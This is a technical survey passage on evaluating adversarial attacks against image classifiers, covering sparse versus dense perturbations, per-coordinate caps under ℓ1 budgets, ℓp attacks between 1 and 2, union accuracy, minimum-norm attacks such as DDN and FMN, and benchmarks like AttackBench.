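Sparse attacks are not in general weaker than dense ones on networks trained to resist dense attacks. The network of Carmon and colleagues keeps 59.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but only about 23 per cent when σ-zero can change 24 of the image's 3,072 channel values. These budgets are not equivalent, because the dense perturbation has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74, while unrestricted changes to 24 values can reach 4.9. The comparison therefore shows only that training for one budget leaves the network vulnerable under another.

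Dense adversarial training still provides some protection. Modas and colleagues thought it made little difference, because on a ResNet-18 it raised the median share of pixels that SparseFool changed only from 1.27 to 2.44 per cent. The benefit is clearer under stronger attacks when k is small. The table gives robust accuracy from the 2026 preprint, in per cent, under sparse-AutoAttack except in the last column.

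| Pixels | Ordinary | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ2-trained | sAT | sAT, Sparse-PGD only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 | 44.3 | 59.7 | 72.9 | 80.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 31.3 | 59.2 | 78.1 |
| 20 | | 6.3 | 4.7 | 35.2 | 75.0 |
| 30 | | 0.7 | 0.0 | 19.5 | 72.0 |

Dense training raised accuracy under attack from about 6 per cent to between 44 and 60 per cent when the attack changed 5 pixels, but the benefit had disappeared by 30 pixels.

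The last two columns are for the same network. Under Sparse-PGD alone, its accuracy barely falls as the budget grows sixfold, which is suspicious because each extra pixel gives the attacker more freedom. The ensemble's results confirm that Sparse-PGD's search was failing. They also show that this network is more robust than the others, because its accuracy declines much more slowly.

Even the strongest attacks fail to find some of the images on which a network can be fooled. GRS and sparse-AutoAttack each fooled the sAT network on images where the other failed. GRS alone left 34.8 per cent of images correctly classified, sparse-AutoAttack alone left 35.2, and the two together left 31.9. On the sTRADES network, the two together left 56.3 per cent, while a single longer run of the earlier version of GRS left 55.3. That network's true accuracy under attack is therefore probably lower still,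 but it has not fallen sharply under a better search, as the 56 per cent measured for the network trained on PGD₀ did.

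## Experiments that hold the budget fixed and vary the spread

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but not how the attacker spreads it. On a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 12 lets the attacker move 12 of the 3,072 coordinates from one end of the pixel range to the other, or move every coordinate by about one of the 255 steps between black and white. Sparse and dense perturbations can both fit within the same budget, so researchers can compare them without converting between norms. To first order, the attacker does best by concentrating the change on the coordinates with the largest gradients. Experiments on real networks show how much weaker the attack becomes when the change is spread out.

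### ℓ1-APGD and the pixel range

PGD adapts poorly to an ℓ1 budget because the best first-order step changes only one coordinate, which makes the search very slow. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proposed the SLIDE attack, which moves the 1 per cent of coordinates with the largest gradients by equal amounts. It then projects the result onto the ℓ1 budget and clips it to the pixel range.

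Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box* that projecting onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipping to the pixel range wastes part of the budget. Suppose two coordinates have values of 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.4, and a step proposes raising them by 0.6 and 0.4. The ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount, λ = 0.3, from both changes so that they add up to 0.4, leaving 0.3 and 0.1. But the first coordinate can rise by only 0.1 before reaching the maximum of 1, so clipping leaves 0.1 and 0.1, half the budget. An exact projection accounts for the pixel range when choosing λ. Here it subtracts only 0.1, and clipping then leaves 0.1 and 0.3, which use the whole budget.

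ℓ1-APGD uses the exact projection and adapts the number of coordinates it changes at each step. For an image of random pixel values and a budget of ε, the best first-order step within the pixel range changes more than 2ε coordinates on average, or more than 24 when ε is 12. Changing so few at a time would still be slow, so the attack begins by changing a fifth of all coordinates at each step. At regular intervals, it resets this number to two thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation so far. It searches within three times the budget for the first 30 per cent of its iterations, within twice the budget for the next 30 per cent, and within the budget itself for the rest.

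The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 budget of 12. SLIDE and ℓ1-APGD each ran for 100 iterations. ℓ1-AutoAttack combines ten 100-iteration runs of ℓ1-APGD, five for each of two losses, with ℓ1 versions of FAB and Square Attack.

| Network trained on | Clean | SLIDE | ℓ1-APGD | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks (Carmon and colleagues) | 90.3 | 19.7 | 13.1 | 8.3 |
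| ℓ2 attacks (Rice and colleagues) | 89.1 | 32.3 | 27.1 | 24.0 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks (MSD) | 82.1 | 53.2 | 49.7 | 46.5 |
| ℓ1-APGD | 87.1 | 66.6 | 61.3 | 60.3 |

Dense attacks at 8/255, which could make a total change of up to 96, left the network of Carmon and colleagues with 59.5 per cent accuracy. An attacker limited to an eighth of that total, but free to concentrate it, reduces accuracy to 8.3 per cent. Concentration clearly matters for a network trained to resist dense attacks, but this comparison does not show whether it matters for ordinary networks.

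### Effective support, Hoyer and Gini

Counting changed coordinates is a crude way to measure spread, because a change of 0.001 counts as much as a change of 0.5. Effective support gives more weight to larger changes:

S = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂².

S equals the number of changed coordinates when they all change by the same amount, and is smaller when the changes are uneven.

The Hoyer measure runs from 0, when every coordinate changes equally, to 1, when only one changes. For an input with N coordinates it is

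H = (√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√N − 1).

The Gini index comes from the study of income inequality. With the absolute changes sorted from the smallest, c₁, to the largest, c_N, it is

G = 1 − 2 Σ (c_k/‖δ‖₁) × (N − k + ½)/N.

All four perturbations in the table have an ℓ1 size of 0.7.

| δ | Changed coordinates | Effective support | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
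| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 1.96 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 2.58 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| (0.175, 0.175, 0.175, 0.175) | 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ratio ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂ in the Hoyer measure is the square root of the effective support. For inputs of the same size, a higher Hoyer value therefore means a smaller effective support, which makes it easier to compare studies that report only one of the two measures.

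### A cap on every coordinate

In their preprint, Shirian and colleagues kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to each coordinate at c. They lowered c from 1, which has no effect, through 64/255, 32/255, 16/255, 8/255 and 4/255 to 2/255. At each cap, they ran three attacks (ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and the minimum-norm attack FMN) on six ordinary networks, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This gave 18 combinations of attack and network. The main ℓ1 budgets were 4 for the two CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet.

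After every step, the capped attacks project the proposed perturbation v onto the nearest one that respects the budget, the cap and the pixel range. The result is a clipped soft threshold:

zᵢ = clip(sign(vᵢ)·max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), lower limit, upper limit).

The lower limit is the larger of −c and −xᵢ, and the upper limit is the smaller of c and 1 − xᵢ. If clipping alone brings the total within the budget, λ is 0. Otherwise the attack uses bisection to find the λ that makes the total equal to the budget. This is the projection from ℓ1-APGD with tighter limits. In the earlier example, a cap of 0.25 would limit the second change to 0.25 and free 0.05 of the budget for other coordinates.

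For each setting, Shirian and colleagues selected the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95 per cent of its uncapped success rate. This cap was 32/255 or tighter in all 18 settings, with a median of 8/255. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97 per cent of their success, the median peak change fell by 80 per cent, and effective support nearly tripled. Because the selection rule guarantees at least 95 per cent of the success rate, the tightness of the caps is a more informative result than the 97 per cent.

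The table gives the results for ℓ1-APGD. Success rates are percentages of the images that the network originally classified correctly.

| Data and network | Selected cap | Success, uncapped | Success, capped | Fall in peak change | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 80% | 2.5 times |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8/255 | 96.9 | 93.0 | 88% | 3.7 times |
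| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 97.5 | 93.9 | 89% | 4.2 times |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2/255 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 97% | 11.3 times |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 89.0 | 85.0 | 97% | 8.4 times |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 transformer | 4/255 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 96% | 7.5 times |

SLIDE needed caps of 8/255 to 32/255, and its effective support grew by 31 to 96 per cent. Requiring 99 per cent of the uncapped success raised the median cap over all 18 settings from 8/255 to 32/255, so the last few successes often depended on larger changes. A larger budget made concentration less necessary. When Shirian and colleagues doubled the budget, from 2 to 4 on the CIFAR datasets and from 10 to 20 on ImageNet, the selected cap tightened in 10 settings and stayed the same in 8.

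Even the capped perturbations could be quite sparse. With a cap of 16/255, a budget of 4 fits into 64 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates. On ImageNet, a budget of 20 with a cap of 4/255 fits into 1,275 of about 150,000 coordinates, less than 1 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that attacks on ordinary networks do not need extreme changes to a few coordinates, but it leaves open whether they would work as well with the same total spread over the whole image. That would change each CIFAR-10 coordinate by only a third of one step between adjacent intensity levels.

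Some of the uncapped success rates are also too low to be good baselines. On the ViT-B/16 transformer, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5 per cent of images without a cap and 78.8 per cent with a cap of 32/255. A cap can never help the attacker in principle, so the uncapped search must have missed many successful perturbations. The success rate at the selected cap of 4/255 was only 85 per cent of the 78.8 per cent rate. The SLIDE comparison may also have favoured the cap, because the capped runs used the exact projection and the uncapped runs used SLIDE's original one.

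Keeping the best of five runs instead of using one reduced this problem on the ImageNet ResNet-50 but did not remove it. Uncapped success rose from 88.7 to 92.4 per cent, and success at a cap of 64/255 rose from 92.7 to 94.4 per cent. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 result looks safer, because ℓ1-APGD with five restarts still kept 95.8 per cent of its success at the selected cap, and a single uncapped run came within 2.3 points of ℓ1-AutoAttack.

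### Equal totals, and clipping afterwards

An attack does not always use its whole budget, so a capped attack might have lower peaks only because it makes a smaller total change. To check this, Shirian and colleagues measured the ℓ1 size of each successful capped perturbation, then ran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its budget. In at least 95 per cent of pairs, the ℓ1 sizes of the two perturbations differed by less than 0.001 per cent.

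| ℓ1-APGD, equal ℓ1 size | Median peak, capped | Median peak, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.063 | 0.306 | 90 | 37 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.016 | 0.457 | 1,770 | 215 |

The differences in peak and spread remained, so the cap had changed how the attack distributed the perturbation. The uncapped attack fooled the network on 99.3 per cent of these CIFAR-10 images and 97.0 per cent of the ImageNet ones, so for most images a concentrated perturbation and a more even one of the same total size both worked. This control cannot rank the two kinds of attack, because it includes only images on which the capped attack had already succeeded.

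A second control tested whether an attacker could run the usual attack and clip the result to the cap afterwards. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16/255, ℓ1-APGD had a success rate of 46.7 per cent with clipping afterwards and 92.2 per cent when applying the cap at every step. For FMN, the rates were 3.8 and 91.9 per cent.

Clipping discards part of the perturbation without redistributing it. If an attack spends a budget of 4 on 20 changes of 0.2, clipping each change to 16/255 reduces the total to 1.25. An attack that respects the cap throughout can spend the other 2.75 on different coordinates. FMN probably suffers most because it looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so even a small reduction can make it fail. Testing the cap only by clipping would wrongly suggest that attacks on this network depend on large individual changes.

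### Networks trained to resist attacks

The results were less uniform for four adversarially trained networks, which Shirian and colleagues tested with ℓ1-APGD and SLIDE. The table shows the selected caps at budgets of 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet.

| Network | ℓ1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ1 attacks | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks (MSD) | 64/255 | 64/255 |
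| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained XCiT transformer | no cap | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained XCiT transformer | no cap | 4/255 |

On the two ℓ∞-trained transformers, ℓ1-APGD lost more than 5 per cent of its successes even with a cap of 64/255. This fits their training, which made them resistant to small changes to many coordinates and so left large changes as the more promising attack. The cap of 4/255 for SLIDE on ImageNet is weak evidence to the contrary. Without a cap, SLIDE fooled the ImageNet network on only 6.0 per cent of images, compared with 20.8 per cent for ℓ1-APGD, so the tight cap preserved the success of an attack that already missed most of the errors ℓ1-APGD found.

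The choice of coordinates also matters. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026), a companion preprint, allowed an average change of 4/255 per coordinate, with a cap on each change that varied around 12/255. An attacker who uses the whole budget must alter roughly a third of the coordinates or more, which is far denser than in the experiments above. The preprint's attack adds a reward for larger changes where the gradient at the original image is large, and a penalty for larger changes elsewhere. On ten adversarially trained networks, it beat the best of three conventional attacks by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points.

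The conventional attacks spread their changes almost evenly, putting about 11 per cent of the total in the tenth of the image with the largest gradients, compared with 19 to 30 per cent for the new attack. Part of the gain came simply from spreading the changes unevenly. On a CIFAR-10 network, success was 10.2 per cent without the reward, 14.2 per cent when it favoured random locations, and 19.6 per cent when it followed the gradient. As Shirian and Vadaei strengthened the reward, success on CIFAR-10 rose to 20.6 per cent, then fell to 14.7 as the changes became too concentrated. They also report that ℓ1-APGD, adapted to the cap, remained stronger than their attack, so the gain partly reflects how badly the conventional attacks suited this budget.

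### The same damage at different values of p

Duhme and colleagues reversed the design by fixing the drop in accuracy instead of the budget. They varied p from 1 to 2, chose the budget for each p that cut a network's accuracy to a third of its original value, and measured how sparse and how smooth the perturbations were. They tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of nine convolutional and transformer architectures on four image datasets.

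APGD cannot run for most of these values of p because it needs a projection, and no efficient one is available for p between 1 and 2. For p above 1, Duhme and colleagues used Auto-Frank-Wolfe (AFW), which Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*. At each step, AFW finds the best perturbation for the linear approximation, within both the budget and the pixel range, and moves part of the way towards it. The set of allowed perturbations is convex, so each step stays inside it and the attack needs no projection.

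Boreiko and colleagues used AFW to show which visible changes would make a robust classifier choose another class. They chose the ℓ1.5 norm as a compromise, because ℓ1 changes gave single pixels unnatural colours and ℓ2 changes altered the background. In a survey, 18 machine-learning researchers judged 38 per cent of the ℓ1.5 images realistic, compared with 34 per cent for ℓ2 and 24 per cent for ℓ1.

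In the experiments of Duhme and colleagues, smoothness generally rose with p and levelled off near p = 1.4. Sparsity fell most steeply between p = 1.4 and 1.8. But the Gini and Hoyer measures of sparsity both had a peak near p = 1.3, and on adversarially trained networks this peak was their maximum over the whole range. The linear model predicts instead that perturbations become steadily more concentrated as p approaches 1.

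Part of the discrepancy comes from a change of algorithm. AFW works only for p above 1, so Duhme and colleagues used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and AFW from p = 1.01 upwards. Sparsity and smoothness both jumped between those two values, although the norms are almost the same. Duhme and colleagues describe the ℓ1-APGD perturbations as sparser than those from AFW in one sentence, but as noticeably less sparse elsewhere. Their counts of changed pixels support the second description for most models.

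Those counts of changed pixels are an imperfect check because they depend partly on rounding. At p = 1.01, the exact solution of AFW's linear problem changes every coordinate with a nonzero gradient, but most of the changes are too small to register in 32-bit arithmetic.

Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak at 1.3 mainly to the change of algorithm. That change cannot fully explain the peak, because AFW produced the perturbations on both sides of it. Perhaps AFW searches less effectively when p is close to 1 and so needs a larger budget to do the same damage. A larger budget would push more coordinates to the end of the pixel range, and the attack would then have to change others. Testing this would require a second algorithm that works across the whole range of p.

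The recommended range of 1.3 to 1.5 also depends on how Duhme and colleagues combined their measures. For each model and dataset, they rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1, then looked for the p that kept all of them high. A small difference in smoothness could therefore count as much as a large difference in sparsity. The best value was about 1.3 for convolutional networks and mostly 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers.

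Because the capped experiment keeps the total budget the same, it isolates how much an attack depends on large individual changes. The experiment with varying p compares the shapes of perturbations that do equal damage, but it cannot show which shape is more efficient because budgets in different norms have no common scale. Both studies show that the norm alone does not determine how concentrated a perturbation is. At equal ℓ1 size, effective support on ImageNet was 215 or 1,770 depending on the cap, and at almost equal p, sparsity depended on the algorithm.

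Duhme and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks had to change more pixels, while Shirian and colleagues found that such attacks relied more on large individual changes. These findings seem to conflict but can both be true, because Duhme and colleagues raised the budget until the attack did enough damage, which leaves room for more changes as well as larger ones. They also trained their networks on attacks with p between 1 and 2, whereas the transformers on which attacks relied most on large changes had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

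### Attackers with a choice of norms

Because a real attacker can choose among kinds of perturbation, Tramèr and Boneh considered one who has a separate budget in each of several norms and uses whichever attack works on a given input. Union accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under all of these attacks. If a network is 60 per cent accurate under ℓ∞ attacks and 50 per cent accurate under ℓ1 attacks, its union accuracy can be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent, depending on how many inputs it gets right under both.

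They proved that robustness to one norm can rule out robustness to another. Their example has two classes, one strong feature of +1 or −1 whose sign usually matches the class, and many weak features whose averages differ slightly between the classes. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and each average differs by 0.04. An ℓ∞ attacker can cancel the difference in all the weak features by changing each by 0.04, but needs a change of 2 to reverse the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker needs a total change of 2 to reverse the strong feature but 400 to cancel the difference in the weak ones. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 and an ℓ1 budget of 2, no classifier can average more than 50 per cent accuracy over the two attacks, the same as always naming one class.

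Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real images are less extreme, but the trade-off appeared there too. Training on several kinds of attack usually gave accuracy 5 to 10 percentage points lower than training on each kind alone. One MNIST network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks seemed robust to all three because it masked its gradients. Its accuracy was only 52 per cent under attacks that use no gradients.

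An attacker could also combine two norms in one perturbation, using half of each budget. For a linear classifier, this is never stronger than the better of the two single-norm attacks. With the gradient (4, 2, 1, 1) from the section on first-order theory, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.8, an ℓ1 budget of 0.4 lowers it by 1.6, and half of each lowers it by 1.2. Tramèr and Boneh found the same pattern in CIFAR-10 networks.

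Union accuracy depends heavily on the chosen budgets, some of which may be redundant. The preprint *S2O* (2026) evaluates CIFAR-10 networks with two sets of budgets, one of which combines 2/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 size of only 0.43, so the ℓ2 budget permits every perturbation that the ℓ∞ budget does. The ℓ∞ attack can therefore lower the measured union accuracy only by finding adversarial examples that the ℓ2 attack missed within its own budget. In the other set, which uses 8/255, 1.5 and 12, neither the ℓ∞ nor the ℓ2 budget contains the other.

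Union accuracy remains low on harder datasets. Another preprint, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), reports a union accuracy of 18.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, up from 15.9 per cent for the better of two earlier methods. The same network had 28.4 per cent accuracy under ℓ1 attacks alone, so an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack caused it to misclassify more than a third of the images it had classified correctly under the ℓ1 attack.

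## Benchmark studies of success against perturbation size

Robust accuracy at 8/255 or at 20 pixels is a single point on the robustness–perturbation curve. Researchers also report the whole curve, or the mean or median size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. These summaries can conflict. Suppose two models classify the same five inputs correctly, and the smallest perturbations that cause errors have the sizes in the first row.

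| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbations | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 2.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 3.5 | 40% | 0% |

A and B have the same median, although B is more robust at a budget of 2.5 and A is more robust at 3.5. A has the higher mean, but only because one input needs a perturbation of 10. Without that input, A's mean would be 2.5.

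The curve starts at the accuracy on unperturbed inputs and drops by a fifth each time the budget reaches another input's smallest perturbation. Benchmarks often summarise the curve by the area under it. For a complete curve, this area equals the mean smallest perturbation, because each input contributes a strip one fifth high and as wide as its smallest perturbation. The comparison also depends on the largest budget measured. Up to a budget of 10, A has an area of 4 and B has 3. Up to 5, both have an area of 3. Up to 4, B has the larger area, at 3 compared with 2.8 for A.

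Averaging perturbation size over only the successful attacks can make a weak attack look strong. In one MNIST comparison in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, an attack that compared class probabilities needed an average ℓ2 size of 2.93 to reach the hardest target class, while the same attack using scores needed 6.03. But the first succeeded on only 18 per cent of images and the second on all of them. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) assigns an infinite size to failed attacks and size zero to inputs the model already misclassifies. The median then stays finite if the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs.

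### Carlini and Wagner's trade-off constant

A minimum-norm attack yields the whole curve from one search per input, because sorting the sizes it finds gives the accuracy at every budget. The search is harder than PGD's, however. An attacker can project a perturbation onto a budget but cannot project it onto the set of misclassified images. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack therefore puts both goals into one sum. In its untargeted form it minimises

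‖δ‖₂² + c·max(margin, 0),

where c sets how much an error is worth relative to a small perturbation. To keep the image valid, the attack writes each pixel value as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises w.

In a linear model, the attack succeeds only if c is large enough. If the margin starts at m and its gradient has ℓ2 norm G, moving a distance d along the gradient changes the sum to d² + c(m − Gd), which is smallest at d = cG/2. The decision boundary is at d = m/G, so the attack reaches it only if c is at least 2m/G². For a margin of 1 and a gradient norm of 2, c must be at least 0.5. If the gradient norm is ten times smaller, c must be at least 50.

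In the linear model, any larger c gives the same perturbation. In a real network, a large c makes the first steps follow the direction that lowers the margin fastest, regardless of perturbation size, and the search often ends at a worse perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for the smallest c that worked. In their comparison of loss functions, they tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 steps for each. In 70 per cent of cases, the smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5 per cent of the best found with any c, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent.

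No single value of the constant c suits every image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger values, which would follow from the formula 2m/G² if their gradients are smaller.

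A perturbation that barely crosses the boundary can also stop working when software rounds the pixels to 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner repaired such cases by adjusting one pixel value at a time, which always worked.

### DDN and FMN

DDN, short for Decoupled Direction and Norm, is Rony and colleagues' ℓ2 attack and has no trade-off constant. It starts with a budget of 1 and repeats four operations:

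- Take a step of fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy.
- If the previous image fooled the network, multiply the budget by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
- Rescale the perturbation so that its ℓ2 size equals the budget.
- Clip the image to the pixel range.

DDN returns the smallest successful perturbation it finds. Near the decision boundary it alternates between success and failure, but the budget still shrinks slowly. If γ is 0.05, one increase and one decrease multiply the budget by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975. On ImageNet, DDN took less than 10 minutes to attack 1,000 images and found better perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's attack, which took over 35 hours.

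DDN suits only the ℓ2 norm, because it stretches every perturbation to the full budget. Pintor and colleagues point out that this prevents a sparse attack from exploring nearby perturbations. Their fast minimum-norm attack, FMN, works with all four norms and shrinks a perturbation only when it exceeds the budget. Until the first success, FMN sets the budget from the linear model:

ε = ‖δ‖ + margin / (dual norm of the gradient).

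FMN then lowers the budget by a small percentage whenever the current image fools the network and raises it by the same percentage otherwise. The percentage shrinks during the run, so the budget settles near the boundary. It follows the gradient of the margin instead of the cross-entropy.

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with four other attacks on 1,000 images per network. They ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the best result. The table gives the median ℓ2 size of the perturbations. BB, the Brendel and Bethge attack, starts from an image of another class and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

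| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | FMN | BB | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.36 |
| MNIST, trained for provable robustness | – | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.61 | 2.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Each figure is an upper bound on the true median. Someone who ran only Carlini and Wagner's attack would conclude that the second network tolerates changes more than three times as large as those FMN found. FMN's 1.23 for that network may also be too high. Its 0.94 for the third network certainly is, because DDN found 0.79 for the same network.

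Careful tuning also helps some attacks more than others. When Pintor and colleagues used one setting for all images, the median perturbation size on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.67 to 0.86 for Carlini and Wagner's attack but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DDN.

### AttackBench and equal query budgets

Published comparisons of attacks often differ in their networks, code and computing time. *AttackBench*, by Cinà and colleagues, removes these differences for 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original code. It uses five CIFAR-10 networks with the full test set, and four ImageNet networks with 5,000 images. Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments, but their breakdown adds up to 650.

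Each attack may use 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or one backward pass. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. Once an attack has used up its queries, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, which stops its progress. The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation found, because some implementations return the last one instead. A fixed-budget attack splits its 2,000 queries among ten perturbation budgets. The benchmark doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds, then bisects between them.

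To score the results, Cinà and colleagues first combine all the attacks by keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. If ε₀ is the budget at which this combined attack leaves no image correctly classified, and ρ is ordinary accuracy, the optimality of an attack is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀ and A* is the area for the combined attack. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best perturbation on every image, and 0 if it fools no correctly classified image within ε₀. The benchmark averages this score over the networks.

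Suppose the best sizes for five inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and one attack finds 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The areas are 4 for the combined attack and 6 for this one, so its optimality is (10 − 6)/(10 − 4), or 67 per cent. If the last size were 100 for both attacks, the score would be (100 − 24)/(100 − 22), or 97 per cent, although the attack's perturbations would still be twice the best size on the other four inputs. One very robust image can therefore raise every score towards 100 per cent, and small differences between high scores may reflect large differences on typical images.

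The table shows the leading attacks, with their average optimality on CIFAR-10 in per cent. PDPGD, primal-dual proximal gradient descent, is another minimum-norm attack.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | ℓ1-APGD, 90.9 | ℓ1-APGD |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9 | APGD, 92.9 | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6 | APGD, 97.5 | Targeted APGD |

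APGD does well even though it is a fixed-budget attack and must use queries to find the right perturbation budget. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or otherwise stop its size from determining the step length, and none of the winning attacks uses a fixed step size. FGSM scores only 63 per cent under ℓ∞.

The ranking depends partly on how each attack is implemented. On CIFAR-10, the original ℓ1-APGD scores 90.9 per cent, but the version in the ART library scores about 26 per cent because by default it restarts five times and uses up its queries before it can try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original APGD code, which defaults to cross-entropy loss, scores 39.1 per cent, while the AdvLib version, which defaults to the DLR loss, scores 97.0 per cent.

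BB is among the worst attacks in AttackBench, where it fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on only about 40 per cent of images, however large the perturbation. Pintor and colleagues had obtained competitive results with BB using code from the same library, Foolbox. They supplied a starting image from another class and kept the best of several runs, whereas AttackBench used default settings, which probably explains much of the gap. The lead designers of σ-zero, DDN and FMN worked on AttackBench, but its code is public, so others can check the ranking.

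### Ensembles that approximate the whole curve

No single attack matched the combined attack on every image, so an evaluator would do better to run several. In their July 2026 preprint, Scionis and colleagues built such ensembles for each of the four norms. They drew on seven minimum-norm algorithms, including a new version of APGD that adjusts its budget during the run, as FMN does. The algorithms could be run with optional restarts and aimed at particular wrong classes.

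An automatic procedure divided the queries among the attacks. Starting from zero, it repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack most raised the ensemble's average optimality per added query on 17 defended networks. It stopped at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can resume a run instead of starting again. DDN, the ℓ2 winner in AttackBench, is in none of the three ℓ2 ensembles, presumably because it found few perturbations that the selected attacks missed.

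Scionis and colleagues then tested the ensembles on 13 other defences, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The table gives the number of defences on which an ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, first by optimality over the whole curve and then by robust accuracy at the standard budget.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Standard budget, 4,000 queries | Standard budget, 12,000 queries |
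|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The gain is clearest under ℓ2, where robust accuracy at the standard budget was on average 1.5 points lower with 12,000 queries than under AutoAttack. On one ImageNet network it was 15.5 per cent, compared with 20.3 per cent under AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was still stronger at the standard budget, by 0.2 points on average.

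The whole-curve comparison is less certain. AutoAttack reports only success or failure at a given budget, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve bends upwards, a straight line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker. Under ℓ∞ the two methods often differ in optimality by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, so this approximation could affect the comparison. The largest ensemble also had more computation than AutoAttack, which used between 192 and 7,006 queries at its standard budgets on these networks.

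### How rankings move with the budget

Scionis and colleagues also ranked all 30 defences under AutoAttack at each of ten budgets. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences changed rank by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet defences changed by at least two places under ℓ∞.

Some of these changes in ranking have little to do with robustness. At very small budgets, the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unperturbed images. At very large budgets, few images are still classified correctly, so a handful of the 1,000 test images can determine several places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, only one pair of defences changed order above the standard budget but not below it.

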